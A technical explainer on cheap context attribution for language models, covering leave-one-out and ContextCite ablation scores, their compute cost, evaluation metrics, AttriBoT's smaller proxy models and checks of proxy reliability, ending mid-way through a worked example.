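# Cheap context attribution with proxy models and learned estimators

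## What ablation scores measure and why they are expensive

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to produce its output. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. To ask a model about documents, people usually paste the documents (the context) into the prompt along with a question (the query). The model's output is the response, and it does not reliably show which sentence of the context it came from.

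Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task "context attribution" in *ContextCite*. They wanted to use it to check responses against the passages behind them, cut long contexts down to the useful part, and detect instructions that an attacker has planted in, say, a web page. In their tests of detecting planted instructions, the planted text ranked as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

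Take a context of four sentences about an invented bridge:

1. The Harlow Bridge crosses the Tern at its narrowest point.
2. It opened to traffic in 1931.
3. A ferry had served the crossing since 1804.
4. The bridge carries about 9,000 vehicles a day.

The query is "When did the Harlow Bridge open?" and the model responds "1931". Sentence 2 of the context contains the answer, but the model may not have used it. The direct way to test whether it did is to delete the sentence, run the model again and see whether "1931" has become less likely.

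The target model is the model whose response someone wants to explain. A source is a piece of the prompt that receives a score. Here the sources are sentences, but they can also be tokens, paragraphs or whole documents. An ablation is a run of the model with some sources missing. Most researchers delete the text, but Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, leave it in place and block the model from using it.

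### Deleting one source at a time

The leave-one-out (LOO) score of source i is the fall in the log-probability of the response when source i goes and everything else stays:

LOO(i) = log p(response | query, context) − log p(response | query, context without source i)

The response stays fixed throughout. The model does not write a new answer to the shortened prompt; it only computes how probable the old answer would have been, which takes a single run (a forward pass) over the prompt and response together. With made-up probabilities and natural logarithms, the bridge example might come out like this:

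| Sentence deleted | Probability of "1931" | LOO score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A score of 4.50 is the natural logarithm of 90, so deleting sentence 2 made the response 90 times less likely. Sentence 3 has a slightly negative score because deleting it removes a competing date, the ferry's 1804, and makes 1931 slightly more likely. Sentence 1 has a small positive score even though it contains no date, perhaps because deleting it leaves the "It" at the start of sentence 2 with nothing to refer to. Deletion often has side effects like this. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a sentence that mentions John is followed by one about Charlie and then one that begins with "He". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

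*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) defines the score using only the second term of the formula, the measurement with the source removed. The first term is the same for every source, so omitting it loses no information about how the sources compare.

### Influence is not support

A high LOO score means that a source influenced the response, not that it supports what the response says. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish corroborative sources from contributive ones. A corroborative source supports or implies a statement, regardless of which model wrote it. A contributive source affected what a particular model produced. Worledge and colleagues defined the contributive kind for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source,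 and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to prompts.

A sentence can influence a response without supporting it, or support it with little influence. If a model misreads a sentence and therefore gets a date wrong, the sentence influenced the response but supports nothing in it. Now suppose the query is "What is the capital of Germany?" and a sentence in the context contains the answer. A model that learned the fact in training might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the sentence and 0.97 without it. The sentence's LOO score is then only 0.02, even though it fully supports the response.

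The German example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which applies the distinction to the citations that models write themselves. In the paper, a citation is faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. The researchers tested Command-R+, which Cohere trained to cite documents, by first collecting its cited answers to real search questions. They then took short phrases from those answers, typically two to four tokens long (such as "Emperor penguin"), added them to the end of other documents and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

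Wallat and colleagues read this as a sign that the model often finds its answer first and then a document that matches it. The evidence is indirect, since they did not delete the cited documents to see whether the answers changed, and citing a relevant document with the right phrase added is not absurd. But if adding two words to a document can get it cited, a model's own citations are a poor substitute for ablation.

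A low score is also ambiguous, because the segment may be irrelevant or the model may already know what it says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns LOO scores into labels by setting negative scores to zero, converting the rest to shares of the total, and comparing each share with an equal split. It labels segments at or above an equal share as support from the context, and the rest as covered by what the model learned in training. In the bridge example, sentence 2 has about 97% of the total, so it counts as support. The ferry sentence is labeled as something the model already knew, although it is merely irrelevant to the question. The rule also labels at least one segment as support whenever any score is positive, however small, because the largest share can never be smaller than an equal one.

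Earlier parts of the response can also hide the context's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If we score the second sentence alone, the context may appear to have had no effect on it, because the first sentence already supplies the year.

### Deleting half the sources at random

LOO tests each source by removing it while keeping all the others. The other common reference, ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.), randomly keeps or drops each source with equal probability, so about half are missing each time.

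1. Draw a few dozen random ablations. Write v_i = 1 if source i stays and v_i = 0 if it goes.
2. For each ablation, compute the probability p of the original response and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, and log-odds do not, which suits a straight-line fit.
3. Fit the linear model log-odds ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + … + w_d v_d, where d is the number of sources.
4. Use the weight w_i as the score of source i.

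The fit needs few runs because it uses LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context has 98 sentences and 32 ablations give a good fit, while ordinary regression would need at least 98. With LASSO and coin-toss deletions, the number of runs grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. k tends to be small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sources whose deletion changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and usually found only a handful, even in long contexts.

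The fitted model is a per-example surrogate. Its weights apply only to the sentences of one prompt, so every new prompt needs its own ablations and fit.

LOO and ContextCite are sometimes presented as two routes to the same quantity, but they are answers to different questions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee set out the reason in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of explanation methods that work by removing inputs. LOO puts all its weight on one comparison, the full set against the full set minus one. A plain least-squares fit over every possible subset gives something else, the Banzhaf value, a quantity from the theory of voting:

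Banzhaf(i) = average, over all subsets S of the other sources, of u(S with i) − u(S)

Here u(S) is the model's output when only the sources in S are present. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves the same equivalence and builds a fast estimator on it. ContextCite's scores only approximate the Banzhaf values of the log-odds, because it uses a small sample of subsets and a penalty that shrinks the weights.

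A sentence's LOO score can differ substantially from its average effect under random ablation. Suppose a question needs two facts, the name of a bridge's engineer and that engineer's birthplace, and each is stated in a separate sentence. The log-probability of the right answer is −0.1 with both sentences present and −4.1 if either or both are missing. Each sentence has an LOO score of 4.0, because deleting it while the other is present lowers the log-probability by that amount. In a random ablation, the other sentence is present only half the time, and when it is absent, deleting this one has no effect. The average effect is therefore 2.0. When two sources repeat the same fact, the LOO score is instead smaller than the average effect. Both measures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The LOO score shows whether this response depended on a particular passage, while the average effect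 may be more useful to someone who plans to remove many passages at once.

The Shapley value, the best-known alternative, also averages over subsets but gives each subset size the same total weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their estimator with Kernel SHAP, a standard Shapley estimator, and found that theirs identified more influential sources, most clearly when they used few ablations. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), however, reports that Shapley scores work better than LOO for deciding which passages to keep, though LOO is a reasonable choice when compute is limited.

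### What a set of scores costs

Exact LOO needs |C| + 1 forward passes for a context of |C| sources, one with everything present and one for each deletion. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, turn this into a count of arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with P parameters needs about 2Pn operations to process n tokens. If every source has T tokens, each shortened context has T(|C| − 1) of them. There are |C| shortened contexts, which gives

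cost of LOO ≈ 2PT|C|(|C| − 1)

The count excludes the pass over the full context because the model already ran it while generating the response. It also excludes the query and response tokens, which are usually few compared with the context.

Exact LOO takes as much computation as processing the entire context |C| − 1 more times. HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages, has about 41 sentences per prompt and 30 tokens per sentence. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 170 trillion operations to process such a context once, and about 6,900 trillion to compute a full set of LOO scores. The computation grows with the square of the number of sources. TyDi QA, whose contexts are whole Wikipedia articles, includes one with 872 sentences. If its sentences were the same length, computing LOO scores for that article would take about 460 times as many operations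 as for the typical HotpotQA prompt.

Dividing the context into smaller sources also increases the computation. Scoring every token of the HotpotQA prompt separately would take about 1,250 passes and about thirty times the computation of scoring its sentences. To keep exact LOO feasible on their test data, Liu and colleagues had to cut Wikipedia articles to ten paragraphs and leave out research papers with sixty or more.

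Random ablation takes less compute than LOO on long contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response. By the operation count above, this is equivalent to about 16 readings of the context, since each ablated prompt is half the usual length. LOO takes 97 readings on their 98-sentence example. ContextCite's runs can also be done in parallel, and one batch works for every statement in the response, but this is still a lot of compute for every prompt.

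LOO repeats some computation, and avoiding the repetition requires knowing a little about how these models are built. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. The weights, called attention weights, are never negative and add up to one, so each is the share of the average that comes from one token. A model with L layers and H heads per layer therefore produces L × H attention weights for every pair of tokens, as a by-product of its normal computation.

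To compute its average, a head uses two lists of numbers for each token: a key, which helps set the token's weight, and a value, which goes into the average. Both depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words have identical keys and values for those words. Software can store these in a key-value cache after the first run and reuse them in the second.

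LOO prompts share long beginnings. When source i goes, sources 1 to i − 1 stay exactly as they were, and only the |C| − i sources after the gap need fresh computation. In the bridge example, LOO without a cache processes three sentences in each of four runs, twelve in all. With a cache it processes 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. In general the sum is

2PT × ((|C| − 1) + (|C| − 2) + … + 0) = PT|C|(|C| − 1)

which is half the original cost. The scores do not change, apart from rounding errors. In practice Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times rather than 2. Part of the shortfall may come from the tokens that the derivation ignores: in their prompts the question follows the context, so every run has to process the question and the response afresh. Even a perfect factor of two leaves a cost that grows with the square of the context.

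### Grading a cheaper score

Anyone who replaces exact ablation with a method that uses less compute needs to measure how much accuracy is lost. Three measures are in common use, and they may rank the same methods differently.

The top-k drop looks at the k sources that a method scores highest, deletes them all together and records the damage:

top-k drop = log p(response | query, context) − log p(response | query, context without the top k sources)

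In the bridge example, suppose k = 2 and a method ranks sentences 2 and 1 highest. If removing them lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.90 to 0.008, the drop is log(0.90 / 0.008) = 4.72. A method that ranked sentences 3 and 4 highest would score close to zero. For k = 1, no method can beat exact LOO, because it tries deleting each sentence and picks the one whose deletion causes the largest drop.

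The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers the whole list of scores. It starts from random ablations of the target model. For each one, add up the scores of the sources that remain; the sum serves as a prediction of how probable the response will be. The LDS is then the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measured probabilities, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For m ablations without ties,

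LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (m(m² − 1))

Here are four ablations of the bridge prompt, again with invented probabilities and with the LOO scores from above as the ones under test:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.62 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.48 | 2 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.006 | 4 |
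| 3 and 4 | −0.02 | 4 | 0.008 | 3 |

Two ranks are off by one, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Both errors are in ablations where the answer was already very unlikely, but they lower the LDS as much as the same errors near the top of the ranking would. The LDS depends only on order, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it.

Mean average precision (mAP), the measure that Liu and colleagues use, compares a cheap method directly with exact LOO on the target model. Most sources in a question-answering prompt have scores near zero, and the order among those is mostly noise. So the first step is to pick out the few that stand clear of the rest, the outlier sources. Liu and colleagues do this with the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, which takes the highest of the N scores and computes

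G = (highest score − mean of the scores) / standard deviation of the scores

If G exceeds a critical value, the source is an outlier. The test then removes it and repeats the calculation on the scores that remain, stopping at the first source that fails or after 50 sources. The critical value is

G_crit = (N − 1)t / (√N × √(N − 2 + t²))

where t comes from the t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, at a significance level of 0.05 divided by 2N.

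The four bridge scores have a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 2.23. For sentence 2 that gives G = 1.50, just over the critical value of 1.48, so it is an outlier. Among the other three, sentence 1 has the highest score, but its G of 1.14 is just under the critical value of 1.15, so the test stops. The test compares each source only with the others in the same prompt, so an outlier in a prompt where no source mattered much can have a lower LOO score than an ordinary source in another prompt.

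With the outliers fixed, the cheap method ranks all the sources. If its ranking puts the n outliers at positions r_1 < r_2 < … < r_n, the average precision for that prompt is

AP = (1/r_1 + 2/r_2 + … + n/r_n) / n

Suppose a prompt has two outliers and the approximate method ranks them first and fourth. Then AP = (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. If a second prompt has one outlier, ranked second, its AP is 0.5, and the mAP over the two prompts is 0.625. A method scores 1 if it ranks every outlier above every other source, even if its estimates of the effect sizes are badly wrong.

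## Running the ablations on a smaller model

Caching can at best halve the cost of LOO. Running the deletions on a smaller language model can save much more, because the cost of a forward pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues made this one of the main parts of AttriBoT, their set of shortcuts for approximating LOO scores. They call the smaller model a proxy and use it as follows:

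1. The target model reads the whole prompt and writes the response.
2. The proxy reads the same prompt with the target's response attached, and computes the log-probability of that response. It does this once with the full context and once more with each source missing.
3. The fall in the proxy's log-probability when source i goes serves as the estimate of the target's LOO score for source i.

The proxy never writes an answer of its own, and it need not be capable of writing the target's. Asked about the Harlow Bridge, a small model might phrase the answer differently or even give the wrong year. That does no harm as long as the probability it assigns to "1931" rises and falls with the same sentences. Here are some invented numbers for a proxy, next to the target's scores from the earlier example:

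| Sentence deleted | Proxy's probability of "1931" | Proxy's LOO score | Target's LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | | |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 0.72 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The proxy puts the sentences in the same order as the target, though its score for sentence 2 is a third too low. To see where such errors come from, let e be the proxy's log-probability of the response minus the target's, for a given version of the prompt. Then

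proxy's LOO(i) − target's LOO(i) = e(full context) − e(context without source i)

If a proxy gives the response a tenth of the target's probability in every version of the prompt, e is the same each time, so the two terms cancel and the LOO scores are exactly right. Errors come only from changes in e between versions. In the table, the proxy gives "1931" less probability than the target does when every sentence is there (e = −0.41), but more when sentence 2 is missing (e = 1.10), so its score for sentence 2 is about 1.5 too low.

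The method needs only the text of the target model's response, so it also works for models available only through an online interface, where users often can't compute the probability of a given text.

### How much compute a proxy saves

If the proxy has P′ parameters, the cost formula for LOO stays the same with P′ in place of P, so

speed-up = 2PT|C|(|C| − 1) / (2P′T|C|(|C| − 1)) = P / P′

The speed-up is the same for short and long prompts because the context length cancels out. For a target model with 70 billion parameters, a proxy with 8 billion gives a speed-up of 8.75, and a proxy with 1 billion gives 70. On the typical HotpotQA prompt, computing a full set of scores takes about 6,900 trillion operations with the 70B model, about 790 trillion with the 8B proxy, and 98 trillion with the 1B proxy. The 1B proxy therefore uses fewer operations for the full set than the 170 trillion the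 70B model uses to process the context once.

The formula slightly overstates the proxy's speed-up. The target computes the probability of its response under the full context while generating it, but the proxy needs an extra pass to do the same. With 41 sources, the extra pass lowers the two speed-ups to about 8.5 and 68. This pass isn't needed if the goal is only to rank the sources.

A proxy also needs less hardware. Liu and colleagues spread each model with more than 15 billion parameters over several GPUs and ran each smaller one on a single GPU. Caching works on the proxy as it does on the target, so the savings from caching and from using a smaller model multiply.

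### The tests on Llama and Qwen

Liu and colleagues chose two target models, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta and Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba, both in versions tuned to follow instructions. The Llama proxies had 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. The Qwen proxies had 32, 7, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 billion. Every prompt contained a question and the documents needed to answer it:

| Dataset | Context | Prompts | Sources per prompt | Tokens per prompt |
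|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Paragraphs from several Wikipedia articles, some irrelevant | 1,000 | 41 sentences | 1,249 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | One Wikipedia article | 1,000 | 50 sentences | 1,592 |
| QASPER | One research paper on language processing | 998 | 38 paragraphs | 4,116 |

For every prompt, the researchers computed exact LOO scores on the target model to find the outlier sources. They then recorded each low-compute method's mAP and GPU time.

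On HotpotQA, the 8B proxy's sentence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with Llama 70B's. The 1B proxy is eight times smaller, but its correlation was only somewhat lower, at 0.88. A few very large scores can dominate a Pearson correlation. Smaller proxies also had lower mAP, meaning they recovered the target's outliers less reliably.

The experiments included four other methods for comparison:

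- Attention weights: add up the attention that a source's tokens receive, over all heads and layers.
- Gradient norm: compute how sensitive the probability of the response is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the source's tokens.
- Embedding similarity: use a small separate model to turn the response and each source into lists of numbers, and score each source by how close its list is to the response's.
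- ContextCite: fit a linear model to random ablations, as described above.

With Llama as the target, no baseline was both faster and more faithful than AttriBoT's methods on any of the three datasets. Even small proxies beat many baselines that used orders of magnitude more compute. ContextCite could match AttriBoT's faithfulness only by using far more compute. The test puts ContextCite at some disadvantage, though, because it measures faithfulness against LOO on the target, which ContextCite does not estimate.

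The attention baseline's mAP was about 10 points higher on Qwen than on Llama, and AttriBoT no longer beat it for the same amount of compute. Liu and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain why attention should match the effects of deletions more closely in one model family than in another. The result is notable because the baseline is crude. It counts every head equally, whether or not that head helps find the answer.

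### Proxies from another family

In the main tests, each proxy came from the same family as its target. Liu and colleagues also tried proxies from other families, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for Qwen 72B. The shortcuts still worked, but the scores were somewhat less faithful than with same-family proxies.

They present this as a test of whether the proxy's training data matters, but models from different families also differ in design, tokenizer and instruction tuning, so the loss could come from any of these differences. All the mismatched proxies had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a 1B model from another family would do.

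Some of the matched proxies had another advantage, because Meta trained the 1B and 3B Llama models partly by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the output probabilities of larger ones, in this case including Llama 3.1 70B. A correlation of 0.88 may therefore be higher than an independently trained 1B model would reach. This helps someone choosing a proxy, since distilled models are easy to find, but it makes the correlation weaker evidence that small models agree with large ones in general.

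Small proxy models have shown similar limits in research on training data attribution, which tries to find the training examples that shaped a model. Researchers often use proxies there because retraining a large model takes so much compute. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that proxies with an architecture similar to the target's remain effective even when their size differs, but that proxies with a different architecture can do substantially worse. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that small models usually predict well how a change in training data will affect a larger one, but that the relationship can break down when the proxy is very small. These results are only suggestive for context attribution, because deleting a sentence from a prompt differs from retraining a model without it.

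### Agreement with human-marked evidence

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences that support each answer. Liu and colleagues used these as a second reference and found that AttriBoT's approximations lost less performance when measured against the human labels than against the target model's LOO scores. A version 300 times faster than exact LOO had an mAP only about 10% lower.

The 10% is a loss relative to exact LOO's mAP against human labels, which is already imperfect. Against the target's own LOO scores, exact LOO has an mAP of 1 by definition, and no approximation can exceed it. A proxy can also find the labelled sentences without resembling the target, because the labels mark the sentences that contain the answer, and any competent reader of the question should depend on those. In the terms used earlier, the labels identify corroborative sources, while LOO is meant to identify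 contributive ones. When the target answers from memory instead of the labelled evidence, a proxy that relies on the evidence will match the labels but give the wrong attributions for the target.

### What "over 300 times faster" refers to

AttriBoT's speed-up of more than 300 times comes from combining several shortcuts. By operation count, the smallest Llama proxy can make attribution 70 times faster. Caching gives another factor of about 1.6 in practice, which brings the total to 112. Another shortcut scores whole paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the best ones. HotpotQA has about four sentences per paragraph, so this can multiply the speed-up by up to roughly four. The product is about 450, so a measured speed-up above 300 is plausible.

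Liu and colleagues also report that attribution at this speed takes a thirtieth of the time it takes to generate the response. Llama 70B needed 18 GPU-seconds to answer a HotpotQA prompt, so computing the scores would take about 0.6 GPU-seconds.

They claim that the fast combinations rank the target's outlier sources better than earlier low-compute methods do, but that doesn't make the scores nearly exact. The greatest speed-ups depend on the smallest proxies, which are also the least faithful. Of the shortcuts mentioned so far, only caching leaves the scores essentially unchanged.

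### Why a small model might agree with a large one

Part of the explanation may be that both models learned to predict the same kind of text. If a question asks for a year and only one sentence gives it, a model of any size can lower its prediction error by using that sentence. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) formalized this intuition by proving, roughly, that two smooth models with nearly the same next-token predictions must also be sensitive to nearly the same input tokens.

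A one-dimensional version shows why. Let f and g be two curves that stay within δ of each other over an interval of length R, and suppose that neither has a second derivative larger than M. Their difference h = f − g can change by at most 2δ over the interval, and its second derivative is at most 2M. Taylor's theorem then limits the difference between their slopes at the start of the interval:

|f′(0) − g′(0)| ≤ 2δ/R + MR

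If the curves are close together and neither bends much, their slopes must also be close. In the full theorem, the slopes are derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the numbers that represent each input token.

Maiorca and colleagues tested the prediction on 26 pairs of models, each pair sharing a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Pairs with closer next-token predictions also agreed more on which tokens mattered, whether the researchers measured importance with derivatives or attention.

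They also compared attention across 67 open models, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, on 850 documents. For each token, they weighted the attention it received by the size of what each head passes on from that token, then averaged over all heads and all later positions. They then computed rank correlations between models, removing the effect of a token's position. The average correlation was 0.889 for models of different sizes from the same family. It was 0.755 for models from different labs trained on different data, with most pairs between 0.55 and 0.87. When the researchers compared profiles from two different documents, the correlation was close to zero, so the agreement depends on the text. The lower correlation between models from different labs fits the finding that proxies from another family work, but less well.

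None of this proves that LOO scores must agree. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one token, but deleting a sentence is a large change. The measurements average over every later position in ordinary documents, whereas an LOO score concerns one response to one question. The theorem also assumes that a model's dependence on earlier text fades with distance, which may not hold when the answer to a question is in a paragraph a thousand tokens back.

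For deletions, a more direct argument needs no smoothness assumption. By the identity at the start of this section, if the two models' log-probabilities for the response differ by at most δ on both the full prompt and the prompt without source i, their LOO scores for that source differ by at most 2δ. The condition on the prompt without source i is harder to meet, because two models may both assign an answer high probability when the prompt contains the evidence but very different probabilities when the evidence is removed.

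*IAM* (Zhao, Li and Zhao, 2025) replaced attention patterns in Qwen2-72B with patterns from smaller Qwen2 models, choosing for each head the most similar pattern the small model had. When patterns in the later half of the layers were replaced, the large model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about a third with patterns from the 7B model and by just over half with patterns from the 0.5B model. The effect depended greatly on which layers were changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing a block of eight layers near the end left accuracy at about 82%, while replacing the first eight cut it to 57%. Small and large models seem to share many attention patterns, but not all.

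*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) examines how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next token well. The distribution of required lengths barely changed between Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. This is a further hint, but weaker evidence than a source-by-source comparison, because two models could have the same distribution and still need different sentences.

### What could separate them

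*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models give more probability to text that resembles what is already in the prompt. Across 20 models from the Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, the smaller ones relied more on literal repetition of tokens, and the larger ones more on similarity of topic and style. The experiments did not involve LOO scores, but the result suggests that a small proxy could overrate sentences that repeat words from the response. For example, if the bridge prompt also included "The town's first cinema opened in 1931", a small model might give "1931" extra probability just because that sentence contains the exact response, even though it doesn't answer the question. The proxy would then score the cinema sentence too high.

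The models can also differ in which facts they learned in training. If the target learned a fact and the proxy did not, deleting the sentence that states it will degrade the proxy's output far more than the target's. Such differences sometimes lead the models to give different answers. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) finds that explanations computed on a cheaper model are more faithful on examples where both models make the same prediction.

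The strongest evidence of disagreement comes from Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*. They fine-tuned the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2 separately for two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They then used LIME and SHAP to find the three words in each input that mattered most to each model. LIME fits a simple model to random deletions, much as ContextCite does, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. To compare two models, they divided the number of words on both lists by the number of distinct words across the two lists. With three words in each list, one shared word gives 1/5 = 0.2 and two give 2/4 = 0.5.

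| Models compared | Method | Sentence inference | Question matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | LIME | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 70B and 13B | SHAP | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 70B and 7B | LIME | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 70B and 7B | SHAP | 0.34 | 0.26 |

When LIME ranked the words, the 70B model typically shared about one of its top three with a smaller model. This doesn't necessarily contradict the correlations of 0.88 and 0.94, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Rai and colleagues used inputs of about 25 tokens, and most words in a short sentence contribute something to its meaning. A HotpotQA prompt contains dozens of sentences, most of them irrelevant, so it is much easier for models to agree on the one or two that matter. Picking exactly three words also means choosing between words with nearly equal scores, whereas the outlier test picks only sources that score well above the rest.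 Meta also trained each Llama-2 size from scratch, without distillation that could have made the models more alike, and the separate fine-tuning may have made them more different.

The explanation method also affects agreement. For the same pair of models on the same task, agreement is 0.21 with LIME and 0.57 with SHAP, so differences between the models cannot explain all of the low agreement in the table. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume AttriBoT's results hold for small sources, because a proxy that reliably finds the right sentence may be much worse at finding the words in it that mattered.

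### Agents and reasoning models

The two targets in the AttriBoT experiments date from 2024, and neither writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Later work has used proxies in newer settings, though usually with a different reference. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. If an agent cancels a flight reservation, for example, an auditor might want to know where it got the reservation number. The agent in the main test ran on GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, so the researchers used open models with 2 or 3 billion parameters to find the earlier step that the action came from.

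One of the methods they tested was plain LOO on the proxy. Over 1,041 questions, it ranked the correct step first in 45% of cases with Qwen3.5-2B, 34% with SmolLM3-3B and 32% with Granite 3.3-2B. The correct step was among the top five in 68%, 57% and 56% of cases. Their own gradient-based method put it in the top five in 81% to 87% of cases and needed only three passes through the model, against an average of 41 for LOO. Their method had the advantage of using the auditor's question. LOO could only score the action as a whole, so it would return the same ranking whether the auditor asked about the reservation number or about which company policy allowed the cancellation.

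A smaller experiment bears on whether a proxy must be able to do what the target does. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues measured how often each proxy would have chosen the same actions as Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are public. Proxies that matched its choices more often were not consistently better at attribution. With the gradient method, two Granite models that often chose different actions found the correct steps more reliably than Qwen3.5-9B did as its own proxy.

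This supports the idea that a proxy need not reproduce the response. But the correct steps came from annotations that a model drafted and people checked, not from deletions on the acting model. If another model can match those annotations better than the acting model does, a high score on this test is weak evidence that a proxy's LOO scores resemble the target's.

Reasoning models, which write a long trace of intermediate steps before the answer, are harder to assess. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) measured how the parts of a trace affect the probability of what comes later, for four such models on five datasets. It found notable differences between models in how those parts depend on one another. These differences don't necessarily count against proxies, because models tend to write different traces, whereas a proxy would score the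 target's trace. No published study appears to have compared a small proxy's LOO scores with those of a large reasoning model on the same trace.

Anyone running such a study would have to decide whether the response includes the reasoning trace or only the answer. A trace that already states the answer can hide the document's influence, as the birth year did in the earlier example about a man's age. If the deletions leave such a trace in place, the proxy and the target may agree closely on scores near zero, which reveals nothing about how the document shaped the reasoning. Scoring the trace together with the answer avoids this, but the proxy's scores must then track the target's over what may be thousands of tokens of reasoning that the proxy could not have written.

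## Checking a proxy before relying on it

Some small models are good proxies for a given target and task, while others are useless. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, by Junhao Liu, Haonan Yu, Zhenyu Yan and Xin Zhang, introduces a method called screen-and-apply for telling them apart. It is meant for targets such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which outsiders can only query through a paid interface. Explaining one output can take 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 can take 50,000 and cost more than $100. Screen-and-apply first queries the target on a sample of prompts to test whether a cheaper model's explanations work nearly as well. If they do, the cheaper model is used to explain most of the remaining prompts.

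### LIME and Kernel SHAP

The researchers tried the method with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which need only a model's outputs. Like ContextCite, both fit a linear model to random deletions, in this study 1,000 altered versions of each input. They differ in how much each version counts in the fit. LIME gives more weight to versions that stay close to the original. Kernel SHAP uses what *ShaplEIG* (2026), a paper on estimating Shapley values, calls a tailored regression objective, so that the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. A version that keeps s of the d sources gets the weight

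(d − 1) / (number of subsets of size s × s × (d − s))

With four sources, a version that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a version that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. *ShapleyOG* (2026), another paper on Shapley estimation, points out that very small and very large subsets always get the largest weights.

The fitted linear model can also predict what the target model will answer when particular sources are missing. The study calls the accuracy of these predictions the explanation's fidelity. If an explanation of the Harlow Bridge answer correctly predicts whether the target will still answer "1931" on 93 of 100 altered prompts, its fidelity is 0.93. A proxy's explanation is also tested against the target's answers, not the proxy's.

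### The task-level check

Before using a proxy on a task, the user compares its explanations with the target's on a few prompts:

1. Draw a prompt on which both models give the same answer.
2. Build one explanation from the proxy and one from the target, and measure how well each predicts the target's answers. Call the results q_proxy and q_target.
3. Compute d = q_proxy − τ × q_target. The study sets τ to 0.9, so d is positive if the proxy's explanation reaches at least nine-tenths of the fidelity of the target's own.
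4. Compute a 99% confidence interval for the average of d, which is mean(d) ± t × s/√n. Here n is the number of prompts so far, s is the standard deviation of d, and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
5. If the whole interval is above zero, the proxy passes. If it is all below zero, the proxy fails. Otherwise draw another prompt, up to a limit of 50. A proxy that is still undecided at the limit fails.

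Here is an invented run:

| Prompt | q_target | q_proxy | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
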